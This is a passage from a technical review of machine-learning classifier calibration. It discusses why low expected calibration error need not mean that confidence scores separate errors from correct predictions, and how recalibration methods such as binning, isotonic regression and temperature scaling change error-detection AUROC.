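How much grouping loss matters depends on the decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating and then applying the right threshold is the best policy for someone who sees only the confidence. It also bounds how much worse this policy is than one based on Q. Suppose that rechecking a prediction costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 4, so rechecking is worthwhile when Q is below 0.75. If the confidence is always 0.8, no predictions are rechecked, and errors cost an average of 0.80 per prediction. Rechecking the risk-prone half would reduce the average cost to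 0.52. That saves 0.28, compared with the lower bound's guarantee of at least 0.10. If an uncaught error costs only 2, rechecking is worthwhile when Q is below 0.5. No input has a Q that low, so the grouping loss adds no cost.

### Calibration along a variable such as age

Estimating grouping loss involves searching for regions that differ in risk, but someone who already suspects a particular variable can check it directly. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2022) group predictions by a variable such as age instead of by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the groups. They call the result variable-based expected calibration error (VECE).

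The clearest example is a small neural network that uses 1994 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After recalibration, its ECE was 1.65%, but its VECE was 9.59% for age, 9.95% for years of education and 7.94% for weekly working hours. The error rate was highest for people around 50 and much lower for the young and the old, while average confidence barely changed with age. The network was therefore overconfident about people between 35 and 65 and underconfident about everyone else. At the worst age, average confidence and accuracy differed by 23 percentage points. Sorting the predictions by confidence would do little to identify the higher risk of error around age 50.

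Before recalibration, ECE and VECE were both 20.67%. Kelly and Smyth prove that the two are equal whenever a model is overconfident at every confidence level and at every value of the variable, since both then equal average confidence minus accuracy. Recalibration removed the general overconfidence but left the model overconfident at some ages and underconfident at others, and these errors largely cancel in ECE.

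The other datasets show smaller differences. Each row gives the result of the best of the standard recalibration methods that Kelly and Smyth report.

| Task | Variable | ECE | VECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | Age | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Cardiovascular disease | Age | 0.74% | 2.04% |
| Response to bank marketing | Age | 2.38% | 2.83% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | Review length | 1.73% | 0.37% |
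| Photographs in ten classes | Human reaction time | 0.80% | 1.12% |

Only the income model has a VECE far above its ECE, and for the Yelp reviews VECE is lower than ECE. The average can also understate the problem for some people. The cardiovascular model was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. These examples show that the problem occurs in real data, but not how common it is.

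In theory the gap can be much larger. Kelly and Smyth show that a two-class model can have an ECE of 0 and a VECE of 0.25, and that with many classes VECE can approach 0.5. Suppose a model has 0.75 confidence in every prediction, and half its predictions are about people under 50 and half about people over 50. It is always right about the younger group and right half the time about the older group. Its AUROC is 0.5. A score that took age into account would reach 0.833, the highest possible for a calibrated two-class model with 75% accuracy. A model can also have a VECE of 0 and an ECE of 0.25.

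Kelly and Smyth also recalibrated separately within at most four age groups. For the income model, this lowered VECE from 9.59% to 2.11% and left ECE at 1.64%. Unlike recalibration on confidence alone, this method can give different confidences to two people of different ages who previously had the same confidence, so it can change how inputs are ranked by their risk of error.

### The selective-classification gap

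If outcomes are partly random, even a score equal to Q will rank some errors above some correct predictions. A fair evaluation of a model's ranking must therefore separate the errors that a better score could have identified from those that no score could. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) offers a way to do this at each level of coverage.

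Their benchmark, called an oracle, is the same perfect ordering that E-AURC uses. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. The selective-classification gap Δ(c) is the oracle's accuracy at coverage c minus the classifier's accuracy on the fraction c of inputs with the highest confidence. Its average over all coverages is E-AURC.

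Let A_c be the inputs that the model accepts at coverage c, and A*_c an equal share of inputs with the highest correctness probabilities. Then

$$\Delta(c)=\underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)-E[Q\mid A^*_c]}_{\text{shortfall of the best ordering}}+\underbrace{E[Q\mid A^*_c]-E[Q\mid A_c]}_{\text{ranking term}},$$

where the first quantity on the right is the oracle's accuracy. The split is exact because E[Q | A*_c] cancels. No ordering based on the inputs can remove the shortfall. The ranking term is the accuracy lost because the model's confidence picks the wrong inputs. Calibration error appears in neither. The shortfall doesn't depend on the model's confidences at all, and the ranking term depends on their order but not on their values.

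In the example with correctness probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, accuracy at a coverage of one half is 1 for the oracle, 0.99 for the best ordering, which accepts the safer half, and 0.80 for the constant confidence, which accepts a random half. The gap of 0.20 between the oracle and the constant confidence is the sum of the best ordering's shortfall, 0.01, and the ranking term, 0.19. Over all coverages, Model A's E-AURC is 0.179, of which 0.047 is unavoidable and 0.132 is due to poor ranking.

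#### A longer bound that fails as printed

Rabanser and Papernot also give a longer bound, which they illustrate with a simulated "two moons" dataset and image classifiers. Under this bound, the gap is at most the sum of a noise term, an approximation term and the ranking term, plus allowances for finite samples, imperfect training and changes in the data. The noise term is the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier on the accepted inputs. The approximation term should measure how much worse the actual classifier is on those inputs. As printed, however, it is the average of |Q − P(Y = 1)|, where Y is the true class, 0 or 1. When the classifier answers 1, Q and P(Y = 1) are equal, so the difference is zero however bad the answer is.

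If P(Y = 1) is 0.1 for every input, a classifier that always answers 1 has an accuracy of 0.1. At 10% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 1, so the gap is 0.9. The noise term is 0.1, since the best classifier would always answer 0. The approximation term is 0, and so is the ranking term, because all inputs are equally risky. The bound is therefore 0.1.

Replacing the approximation term with the difference between the best classifier's correctness probability and Q repairs the bound. In this case the term becomes 0.8, and the bound equals the gap. But the noise and approximation terms then always add up to the model's error rate on the accepted inputs, which is at least as large as the gap. The repaired bound therefore holds even without the ranking term, so unlike the two-part split, it doesn't show how much poor ranking contributes to the gap.

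A model can also abstain to improve calibration instead of accuracy. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a second network to reject inputs on which the model's confidence is unreliable, so that the accepted predictions are better calibrated. This wouldn't help in the example, because the model is already calibrated when it accepts every input, and rejecting the risk-prone half wouldn't improve its calibration.

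### Multicalibration and loss prediction

Many of these failures would disappear if confidence had to match accuracy within subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed this condition, called multicalibration, as a fairness standard in 2018. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines it for predictions of any yes-or-no outcome. Here, the outcome is whether the classifier is right.

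Multicalibration error is defined using a set of test functions, each of which assigns every input a weight w between −1 and 1. The error is the largest value of |E[(Z − S)w]| over the set. A function that equals 1 in one subgroup and 0 elsewhere tests whether average confidence matches accuracy in that subgroup. The weight can also depend on the confidence, so the test covers each confidence level within a subgroup. In the example, a function that equals 1 on the risk-prone half and 0 elsewhere gives 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, although ECE is 0.

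Gollakota and colleagues prove that multicalibration is closely tied to whether an auxiliary model can predict the classifier's loss better than the classifier's own confidence does. Under the squared loss, (Z − S)², a confidence of 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it equals the true probability of being right. In the example, the true expected loss is 0.046 on the safer half and 0.274 on the risk-prone half. An auxiliary model that could distinguish the halves would predict these values instead of 0.16. This would lower the mean squared error of the loss prediction by 0.114² ≈ 0.013, which is the auxiliary model's advantage.

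For a set F of auxiliary models, and test functions built from the differences between their predictions and the classifier's own estimate, the theorem states that

$$\tfrac12\max_{F}\ \text{advantage}\;\le\;\text{multicalibration error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{F'}\ \text{advantage}}.$$

F′ also contains combinations of the models in F with the classifier's own estimate. If no model in F′ has an advantage, the confidence passes every test, and if it passes every test, no model in F has an advantage. This is because the loss differs from the classifier's own estimate by (Z − S)(1 − 2S), so an auxiliary model can improve on that estimate only if its corrections are related to Z − S. Such corrections identify inputs where the confidence is too high or too low.

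The result depends on what information the auxiliary model receives. An advantage reveals ordinary miscalibration if the model receives only the confidence, and can reveal failures of multicalibration if it also receives the input. A hospital might also have the patient's history, which the original classifier never received, and so might predict errors that no analysis of the classifier's own inputs could find.

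#### What multicalibration implies for error ranking

This stronger form of calibration does bear on finding mistakes. The average of (Q − S)² equals calibration loss plus grouping loss, and it limits the ranking term at every coverage:

$$\text{ranking term at coverage } c\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,E(Q-S)^2}{c}}.$$

To see why, let δ be 1 for inputs that only the best ordering accepts, −1 for inputs that only the model accepts, and 0 for the rest. The ranking term is E[Qδ]/c. Since the model accepts the inputs with the highest confidence, E[Sδ] cannot be positive, so the ranking term is at most E[(Q − S)δ]/c. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[(Q − S)δ] by the square root of E[(Q − S)²]E[δ²]. E[δ²] is at most 2c, which gives the result.

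If the auxiliary model directly predicts whether the classifier is wrong, its largest possible advantage is E(Q − S)². When no model of any kind has an advantage, the confidence equals Q, and the ranking is as good as the inputs allow.

Rabanser and Papernot state a similar bound without the division by c, and it fails at low coverage. Suppose a model always reports a confidence of 0.8, but is always right on 1% of inputs and right 79.8% of the time on the rest. At 1% coverage, the best ordering has an accuracy of 1 and the model's ordering has an accuracy of 0.8, so the ranking term is 0.2. Their bound is only 0.028, which is too low. With the division, it is 0.28.

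A large advantage can come from ordinary miscalibration, but they also treat it as proof of poor ranking. Model C ranks its errors perfectly, giving 0.65 to its correct predictions and 0.55 to its wrong ones, yet an auxiliary model could have an advantage of 0.159 by replacing those confidences with 1 and 0. An advantage indicates grouping loss only if the model is already calibrated.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on records of credit defaults and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups respectively, defined by features such as occupation and education. The auxiliary models had a larger advantage when the classifier's worst subgroup was less well calibrated. For classifiers that were well calibrated overall, including logistic regression and random forests, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. On these datasets, good average calibration hid little that the auxiliary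 models could find. In text experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, multicalibration improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration did, and required less computation than training the model further.

The tests can miss unequal risk if the subgroups are badly chosen. If the risk-prone half in the example contains half the men and half the women, the model is calibrated for each sex, but its AUROC is still 0.5. The definition also weights each subgroup by its size, so a gap of 0.3 in a subgroup that makes up 1% of inputs contributes only 0.003. Testing more and smaller subgroups requires more labelled data. At a confidence of 0.5, squared loss is 0.25 whether the prediction is right or wrong, so an auxiliary model has nothing to predict there, even if the confidence is badly off. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

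Multicalibration does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence scores can distinguish its errors from its correct predictions either. If every input has a 0.8 probability of being classified correctly, a constant confidence of 0.8 is calibrated within every possible subgroup, but no score based on the inputs can separate errors from correct predictions better than chance.

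## Simulations where the truth is known

On real test data, researchers can only estimate correctness probabilities. In a simulation, they choose the probabilities and draw the outcomes at random, so they can change a model's calibration without changing how it ranks inputs, or the reverse. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) treats known class probabilities as essential for synthetic data in calibration research. Most calibration studies still use real data and approximate the probabilities by binning, according to *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025).

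Simulations also let researchers check ECE against the true calibration error. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) did this for four artificial relationships between confidence and accuracy. The usual ECE estimate did very well on three of them, but on the fourth its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data.

### Changing calibration but not ranking

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, which mainly benchmarks confidence scores on medical images, includes a small simulation of two models. The researchers drew 10,000 probabilities p evenly between 0 and 1 and made each prediction right with probability p. The two models made identical predictions, but one reported p as its confidence and the other reported 0.9 + 0.1p.

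The first model was calibrated, and its measured ECE of 0.02 came only from sampling noise. The second model's confidence was never below 90%, but it was right only half the time, and its ECE was 0.45. Both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82, because the second model's confidence, 0.9 + 0.1p, rises with p and so ranks the predictions in the same order. The identity for calibrated models gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83, since two random points between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average.

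The second model's overconfidence only changes the threshold someone would use to choose which predictions to recheck. To recheck every prediction with p below 0.5, they would use a threshold of 0.5 for the first model and 0.95 for the second.

### The calibrated size ratio and confidence-weighted accuracy

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, ran a much larger set of simulations to test two new metrics. The calibrated size ratio (CSR) measures overconfidence, with extra weight on errors made at high confidence:

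$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{conf}_i}.$$

An error at 90% confidence adds 10 to the sum, and one at 99% adds 100. In a calibrated model, a fraction 1 − c of the predictions with confidence c are wrong, and each error adds 1/(1 − c), so the ratio is 1 on average. A ratio of 10 means a calibrated model would be expected to make the same errors, at the same confidences, on a dataset ten times as large.

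Even a calibrated model's ratio varies by chance. If c_i is the confidence of prediction i, the standard deviation is about

$$\sigma=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}.$$

Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert the number of standard deviations above 1 into a "risk probability". One standard deviation gives 84% and three give 99.9%. This number is one minus a p-value, not the probability that the model is overconfident.

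Confidence-weighted accuracy (cwA) is the share of all the confidence a model hands out that goes to correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{cwA}=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\mathrm{conf}_i}{\sum_{i}\mathrm{conf}_i}.$$

The cwA equals ordinary accuracy if every confidence is the same, and is higher if correct predictions get more confidence on average than incorrect ones. Models A and B both have a CSR of 1, but their cwAs are 0.80 and 0.842, so only cwA shows that Model B's confidence is more informative.

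However, cwA depends on the confidence values, not just their order. Model C ranks its errors perfectly, yet its cwA is 0.825, lower than Model B's. In the simulation with confidences p and 0.9 + 0.1p, the rankings are identical but the expected cwAs are 0.67 and 0.51.

### A tiny ECE with an enormous size ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any set of N predictions with at least one error, some choice of confidences makes ECE less than 1/N and the CSR as large as desired. The proof builds such a choice:

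1. Set one wrong prediction aside. Give the others confidences that match their accuracy in every bin, for example by giving them all a confidence equal to their overall accuracy.
2. Give the remaining error a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. This puts it in the top bin.
3. ECE can be written as 1/N times the sum, over bins, of the absolute difference between the number of correct predictions and the total confidence. The other predictions contribute nothing to these differences. The error contributes 1 − δ, so ECE is (1 − δ)/N, which is below 1/N.
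4. The same error adds 1/(Nδ) to the CSR. To make the CSR exceed a chosen number Λ, take δ smaller than 1/(NΛ).

If step 1 gives some correct predictions a confidence of exactly 1, those confidences must be lowered slightly, because the CSR requires every confidence to be below 1. The reduction can be small enough to keep ECE under 1/N.

With 1,000 predictions and δ equal to one billionth, ECE is just under 0.001 and the CSR is about a million. But one extremely confident error hardly affects the ranking. If 200 predictions are wrong, changing the confidence of one of them can change the error-detection AUROC by at most 0.005. The proof therefore shows that ECE can be low despite a rare, extremely confident mistake, which is a different problem from confidence generally failing to separate errors from correct predictions.

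### Ten distributions of confidence

In the simulations, the researchers drew confidences from each of ten distributions, then made each prediction right or wrong at random according to one of eight rules, or regimes. Under the calibrated regime, a prediction with confidence c is right with probability c. The paper gives sample sizes from 100 to 1,000,000, but its tables stop at 100,000.

The table shows the results for that regime, averaged over sample sizes. The gain is the fraction of the gap between ordinary accuracy and 1 that cwA closes. Martin-Maroto and colleagues don't report error-detection AUROC, so the last column is calculated from the identity for calibrated models.

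| Distribution of confidence | Accuracy | cwA | Gain | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Mostly near 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22% | 0.84 |
| Mostly near 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 22% | 0.84 |
| Near 0 or near 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 62% | 0.94 |
| Even from 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Even from 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Bell curve around 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 5% | 0.63 |
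| Very strongly skewed towards 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.94 |
| Very strongly skewed towards 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 41% | 0.96 |
| Bell curve around 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 9% | 0.67 |

All ten models are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROCs range from 0.63 to 0.96. AUROC varies widely even between models with high accuracy. The model with confidences spread evenly from 0.8 to 1 is right 90% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.69, while the one with confidences very strongly skewed towards 1 is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.96.

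For a calibrated model, the gain equals the variance of the confidences divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is accuracy. This is resolution divided by uncertainty in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Like resolution, the gain can rank models differently from AUROC. For example, the model with confidences near 0 or 1 has the largest gain but not the highest AUROC.

Some of these distributions are unrealistic, because the simulated task has two classes and an ordinary two-class classifier never has a confidence below 0.5.

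### Eight calibration regimes

In the other seven regimes, confidence doesn't match accuracy. Three make the model underconfident, three make it overconfident, and one gives every prediction a 0.5 probability of being right, whatever its confidence. The researchers ran every combination of distribution and regime 100 times, with 1,000 predictions per run, for 8,000 runs in total.

The next table gives the average measured CSR for confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ECE and AUROC are the exact values implied by each regime.

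| Probability of being right at confidence c | ECE | CSR | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (calibrated) | 0 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 + 0.8c | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| √c | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Random between c and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 − √(1 − c) | 0.17 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.5c | 0.25 | 8.83 | 0.72 |
| Random between 0 and c | 0.25 | 6.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.25 | 0.50 |

ECE is 0.25 in four regimes. In three of them, higher confidence still means a higher chance of being right, and the AUROC is 0.72. In the fourth, confidence is useless for finding errors. CSR doesn't distinguish the fourth regime either, because its value there, 7.25, lies between its values in two regimes where confidence is informative. But cwA does, with no gain in the fourth regime and an 11% gain in the regime where accuracy is 0.5c.

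The CSR did detect overconfidence, as intended. Across all ten distributions, the average risk probability was at least 87% in the three overconfident regimes and at most about 6% in the three underconfident ones. In the calibrated regime, the ratio exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation in 293 of 3,000 runs (about 10%), less than the 16% expected under a normal distribution. With only 100 predictions, it exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations in 7 of 1,000 runs, about five times the expected rate.

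The CSR can be reassuring even when confidence doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong. In a simulation where confidences were mostly near 0 and every prediction had a 0.5 chance of being right, the risk probability was 0%.

### Fifteen real datasets

Martin-Maroto and colleagues then applied the metrics to fifteen real classification datasets, ten with two classes and five with more. The datasets include income, credit and medical records as well as the image sets CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers compared its original confidences with those recalibrated by isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, and by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. Mean accuracy was 0.855 in all three cases.

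| Confidences | Mean cwA | Datasets with CSR more than 1σ above 1 | More than 3σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.876 | 6 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 11 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 3 | 0 |

On the income data, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 but raised the CSR from 0.95 to about 33,200. The CSR rose because isotonic regression assigns a confidence of 1 to the highest-scoring group of predictions if none of them is wrong in the recalibration data. Any test error in that group then counts as a mistake made with complete certainty.

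The ratios are huge because the researchers capped confidence at 1 − 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. Each error at the cap adds 100 million divided by N to the ratio. On the diabetes data, with 154 test predictions, one such error produces almost all of the ratio of 649,352. A different cap would give a very different number. A set of accelerometer recordings, before recalibration, is a better example of overconfident errors occurring despite low ECE. ECE was only 0.009, but the CSR was 3.36, with a risk probability of 99.6%.

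The breast cancer results also show a ranking failure. Three of the 114 test predictions were wrong, and after isotonic regression the CSR was 2.6 million, the largest value possible with three errors under the cap, so all three errors must have had a confidence of 1. No correct prediction could rank above them, so the error-detection AUROC was at most 0.5. Recalibration also raised ECE on this dataset from 0.025 to 0.045, and the increase was some warning of the problem. With only three errors, the result could easily have been different on another sample of patients.

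Before recalibration, ECE was between 0.029 and 0.033 on five of the datasets: income, bank marketing, credit, obesity and wine. The gain from weighting by confidence ranged from 8.7% for credit to 26.6% for obesity. The gain doesn't measure ranking alone, but these datasets suggest that confidences with similar ECEs can differ greatly in how useful they are. The paper also reports task AUROCs for these datasets, which measure how well the classifier separates the classes, not how well its confidence separates correct predictions from errors.

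### Where poor ranking comes from

These simulations specify confidences directly, so they don't show how a trained classifier comes to rank its errors badly. Rabanser and Papernot investigated this with "two moons", a standard artificial dataset in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They varied the noise in the points, the strength of the classifier and the position of the test data, then compared accuracy at each coverage with that of the oracle's perfect ordering. They present the results as curves and don't give numerical values for the gaps.

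The noise level, which controls how far points scatter from their crescents, was 0.1, 0.33, 0.66 or 1.5. More noise lowered accuracy across the coverage curve. When the crescents overlap, points from both classes occupy the same positions, so a score based on position cannot separate the points the classifier will get wrong from those it will get right. A good score can still give these points lower confidence than points in regions with only one class.

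The weaker classifier was logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line. The stronger was a small neural network, which can fit a curved boundary. Logistic regression had the larger gap. Its confidence depends only on a point's distance from the line, so where the tip of a crescent crosses the line, its confidence in the wrong answer is higher for points farther past it.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute this gap to the classifier's limited capacity. But if the crescents barely overlap, the classifier is almost certain to be right at some positions and almost certain to be wrong at others, so a score based on position could rank the errors almost perfectly. Nearly all of the loss is then in the ranking term of the two-part split of the selective-classification gap. A weak classifier can therefore have errors that are easy to find, provided its confidence comes from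 something more flexible than the classifier.

To test shifted data, the researchers trained the classifier on the original crescents and tested it on points they had slanted sideways, rotated by 30 degrees or moved by a fixed distance. The labels stayed the same, but many points ended up where the classifier had learned to expect the other class. The curves fell further below the oracle's, so abstaining on low-confidence inputs no longer isolated the easy ones. The two-moons results identify causes of poor ranking, but they don't include ECE, so they don't show whether calibration would have revealed it.

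Metrics also conflict in regression, where models predict quantities instead of classes. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, found that uncertainty metrics ranked the same models differently on 16 real datasets and 10 noise-free synthetic ones.

Simulations prove that good calibration and good error ranking don't always occur together, but they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers choose the probabilities. If the correctness probabilities in the 10,000-prediction simulation had ranged from 0.8 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the overconfident model's ECE would have been about 0.09 instead of 0.45, and both models' AUROCs would have been 0.69 instead of 0.82. Only measurements on trained classifiers can show which values are typical.

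## Recalibrating a trained model

Researchers recalibrate a trained classifier on held-out data to lower its ECE, then check whether its confidence separates errors from correct predictions better than before. If recalibration does not change the predicted classes, the classifier makes the same mistakes before and after, so any change in error-detection AUROC comes from the confidences.

### Order-preserving maps and ties

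Many recalibration methods pass each confidence through a single function. If the function is strictly increasing, it keeps the confidences in the same order and preserves ties. AUROC cannot change, because it depends only on how correct predictions rank against wrong ones. AURC and E-AURC cannot change either, because a selective classifier accepts the same inputs at each coverage.

Such a map can lower Model C's ECE from 0.39 to 0 by changing confidences of 0.65 to 1 and 0.55 to 0, and this leaves its AUROC at 1. The new confidence is no longer a class probability, so the two-class ceiling on AUROC doesn't apply. No such map can raise Model A's AUROC above 0.5, because any function of its constant confidence is another constant.

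Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because its step function is flat between steps. Histogram binning is not strictly increasing either. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on held-out data. Both methods give the same confidence to some predictions that previously had different ones. In the extreme case, a single bin would turn Model B into Model A, leaving ECE at 0 but lowering AUROC from 0.781 to 0.5.

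The size of the loss depends on what the bins contain. Suppose bin m holds a share u_m of all correct predictions and a share v_m of all wrong ones, and the original confidences ranked the errors inside it with an AUROC of A_m. If the bins stay in order, binning changes the overall AUROC by

$$-\sum_m u_m v_m\left(A_m-\tfrac12\right),$$

because every pair inside a bin now counts as half. For a calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, ten equal-width bins lower AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.830. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, they fill only two of the ten bins, and AUROC drops from 0.685 to 0.639. ECE is 0 in all four cases.

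Isotonic regression is more selective, merging neighbouring confidences only where accuracy fails to rise with confidence. In the data used for fitting, the most confident predictions in a merged group, however many one takes, are no more accurate than the group as a whole, so ranking the group by confidence is no better than chance. Merging therefore never lowers AUROC on that data and may raise it. AUROC can still fall on new data, where the lost distinctions may have been useful.

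Rabanser and Papernot classify both methods as order-preserving and conclude that they do not change the selective-classification gap. This is true only if no ties arise, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that binning destroys the order within each bin.

### How temperature scaling changes the order

Temperature scaling acts on the raw class scores instead of the confidence. If rival class j has a raw score d_j below the top score, then

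$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap gives a higher confidence at every T. The order of the inputs depends on the gap alone, so T cannot change it. With three or more classes, it can:

| | Gaps to the two rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 and 10 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| Input 2 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.752 | 0.552 |

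Input 2 has the higher confidence until the temperature T reaches about 1.15, after which input 1 does. At low temperatures, the class with the second-highest score dominates the sum, and for input 1 that class is only one point below the top. At high temperatures, classes further from the top count for more, and input 2 has two that are moderately close. As T approaches 0, the ranking of inputs by confidence approaches their ranking by the gap between the top two scores. As T grows without limit, it approaches their ranking by the gap between the top score and the average score.

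Whether the swap helps depends on which prediction is wrong. If the prediction for input 1 is wrong and the one for input 2 is right, raising T from 1 to 2 puts a correctly ordered pair in the wrong order.

On some networks, temperature scaling can reorder many pairs of inputs, because their confidence curves cross somewhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example similar to the one above but argue that temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small share of inputs, because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. The crossings are isolated, but two inputs can stay swapped after their curves cross, as they do in the example above for every T above 1.15.

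### Four methods on the same network

In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) applied a range of recalibration methods to 26 ImageNet networks. They used half of the 50,000 validation images for recalibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. For three of the four methods below, they fitted a single function to predict whether the network's prediction is correct. Neither this approach nor temperature scaling, the fourth method, changes the predicted classes. The results below are for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

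| Method | ECE (points) | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.15 | 0.8053 |
| Beta calibration | 2.20 | 0.8053 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.68 | 0.8049 |
| Histogram binning | below 1 | 0.7996 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.25 | 0.8593 |

On ResNet-50, beta calibration, which fits a smooth increasing curve, removed about 95% of the calibration error and left AUROC the same to four decimal places. AUROC was also unchanged to that precision on the other 25 networks. Using ECE to judge how well ResNet-50 flags its mistakes would therefore suggest a large improvement where there was none. Temperature scaling left more calibration error than the other three methods and was the only one that improved the ranking.

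Isotonic regression changed AUROC by less than 0.001 on each of the 26 ImageNet networks. Histogram binning lowered it on all of them, by 0.003 to 0.020. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, where binning cut the average ECE of four convolutional networks from 1.77 points to 0.43 but lowered their AUROCs by 0.058 to 0.077. These networks are right on most images and give most of them a confidence near 1, so binning probably put many correct predictions in the same bin as confident errors.

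Le Coz and colleagues recommend histogram binning for accurate probabilities, but temperature scaling or isotonic regression for ranking predictions. In their tests, a different version of isotonic regression, which fits a separate function for each class, raised AUROC to 0.869 on ResNet-50. This version can change which class has the highest probability, and therefore which predictions are wrong, so the AUROC gain doesn't measure ranking alone.

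The same problem affects vector scaling, which adjusts each class's raw score separately. Le Coz and colleagues report mixed results, with AUROC rising on 16 of the 26 ImageNet networks, although Rabanser and Papernot cite them as showing that vector scaling consistently lowers it.

### Why studies of temperature scaling disagree

Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their 523 ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images and tested the result on the other 45,000. AUROC usually improved, often considerably, and the weakest families of networks nearly matched the middling ones. AUROC tended to rise for networks with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall for those with one above 1. The temperature didn't similarly predict whether ECE would improve. For some networks ECE rose, because the fitting procedure minimises a different quantity, the negative logarithm of the probability given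 to the true class.

Rabanser and Papernot found instead that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left E-AURC almost unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, five times each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models.

Le Coz and colleagues found both results. Temperature scaling raised AUROC on 23 of their 26 ImageNet networks, by up to 0.054. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it changed the AUROC of every convolutional network by less than 0.001, although average ECE fell from 1.77 to 1.20 points on CIFAR-10 and from 6.04 to 4.65 points on CIFAR-100. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, as they tested different networks on different data.

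#### Number of classes

The more classes there are, the more temperature scaling can reorder inputs. On three text tasks with three classes each, it changed the AUROC of fine-tuned language models by at most 0.006. On one of these tasks, the DynaSent sentiment test, it lowered the average ECE of two RoBERTa models from 16.1 to 12.1 points and raised their AUROCs by less than 0.002.

Even with many classes, temperature scaling may barely change AUROC if the model is already well calibrated. CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, had an average ECE of only 1.96 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling therefore had little to correct, and AUROC changed by less than 0.001. On CIFAR-100, where CLIP's average ECE was 10.37 points, AUROC rose by an average of 0.01.

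#### Fitted temperature

A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it suits underconfident networks. Le Coz and colleagues found that most of their ImageNet networks were underconfident. ResNet-50 was extremely underconfident, which is common after training with label smoothing or mixup. Networks trained on CIFAR in the ordinary way tend to be overconfident and need a temperature above 1. Galil and colleagues saw AUROC fall more often at temperatures in that range.

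A likely reason why low temperatures help is that they remove the influence of hundreds of irrelevant classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes sees two images:

- On the first, the nearest rival is 3 points behind the top class and the other 998 classes are 7 points behind. The confidence is 0.51, because the 998 unlikely classes together take almost half the probability.
- On the second, the nearest rival is only 0.5 points behind and the others are 10 points behind. The confidence is 0.61, although the network can barely choose between two classes.

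At T = 0.5 the confidences become 0.997 and 0.73, so the near-tie now has the lower confidence. If near-ties are wrong more often than predictions whose remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes, lowering T improves the ranking.

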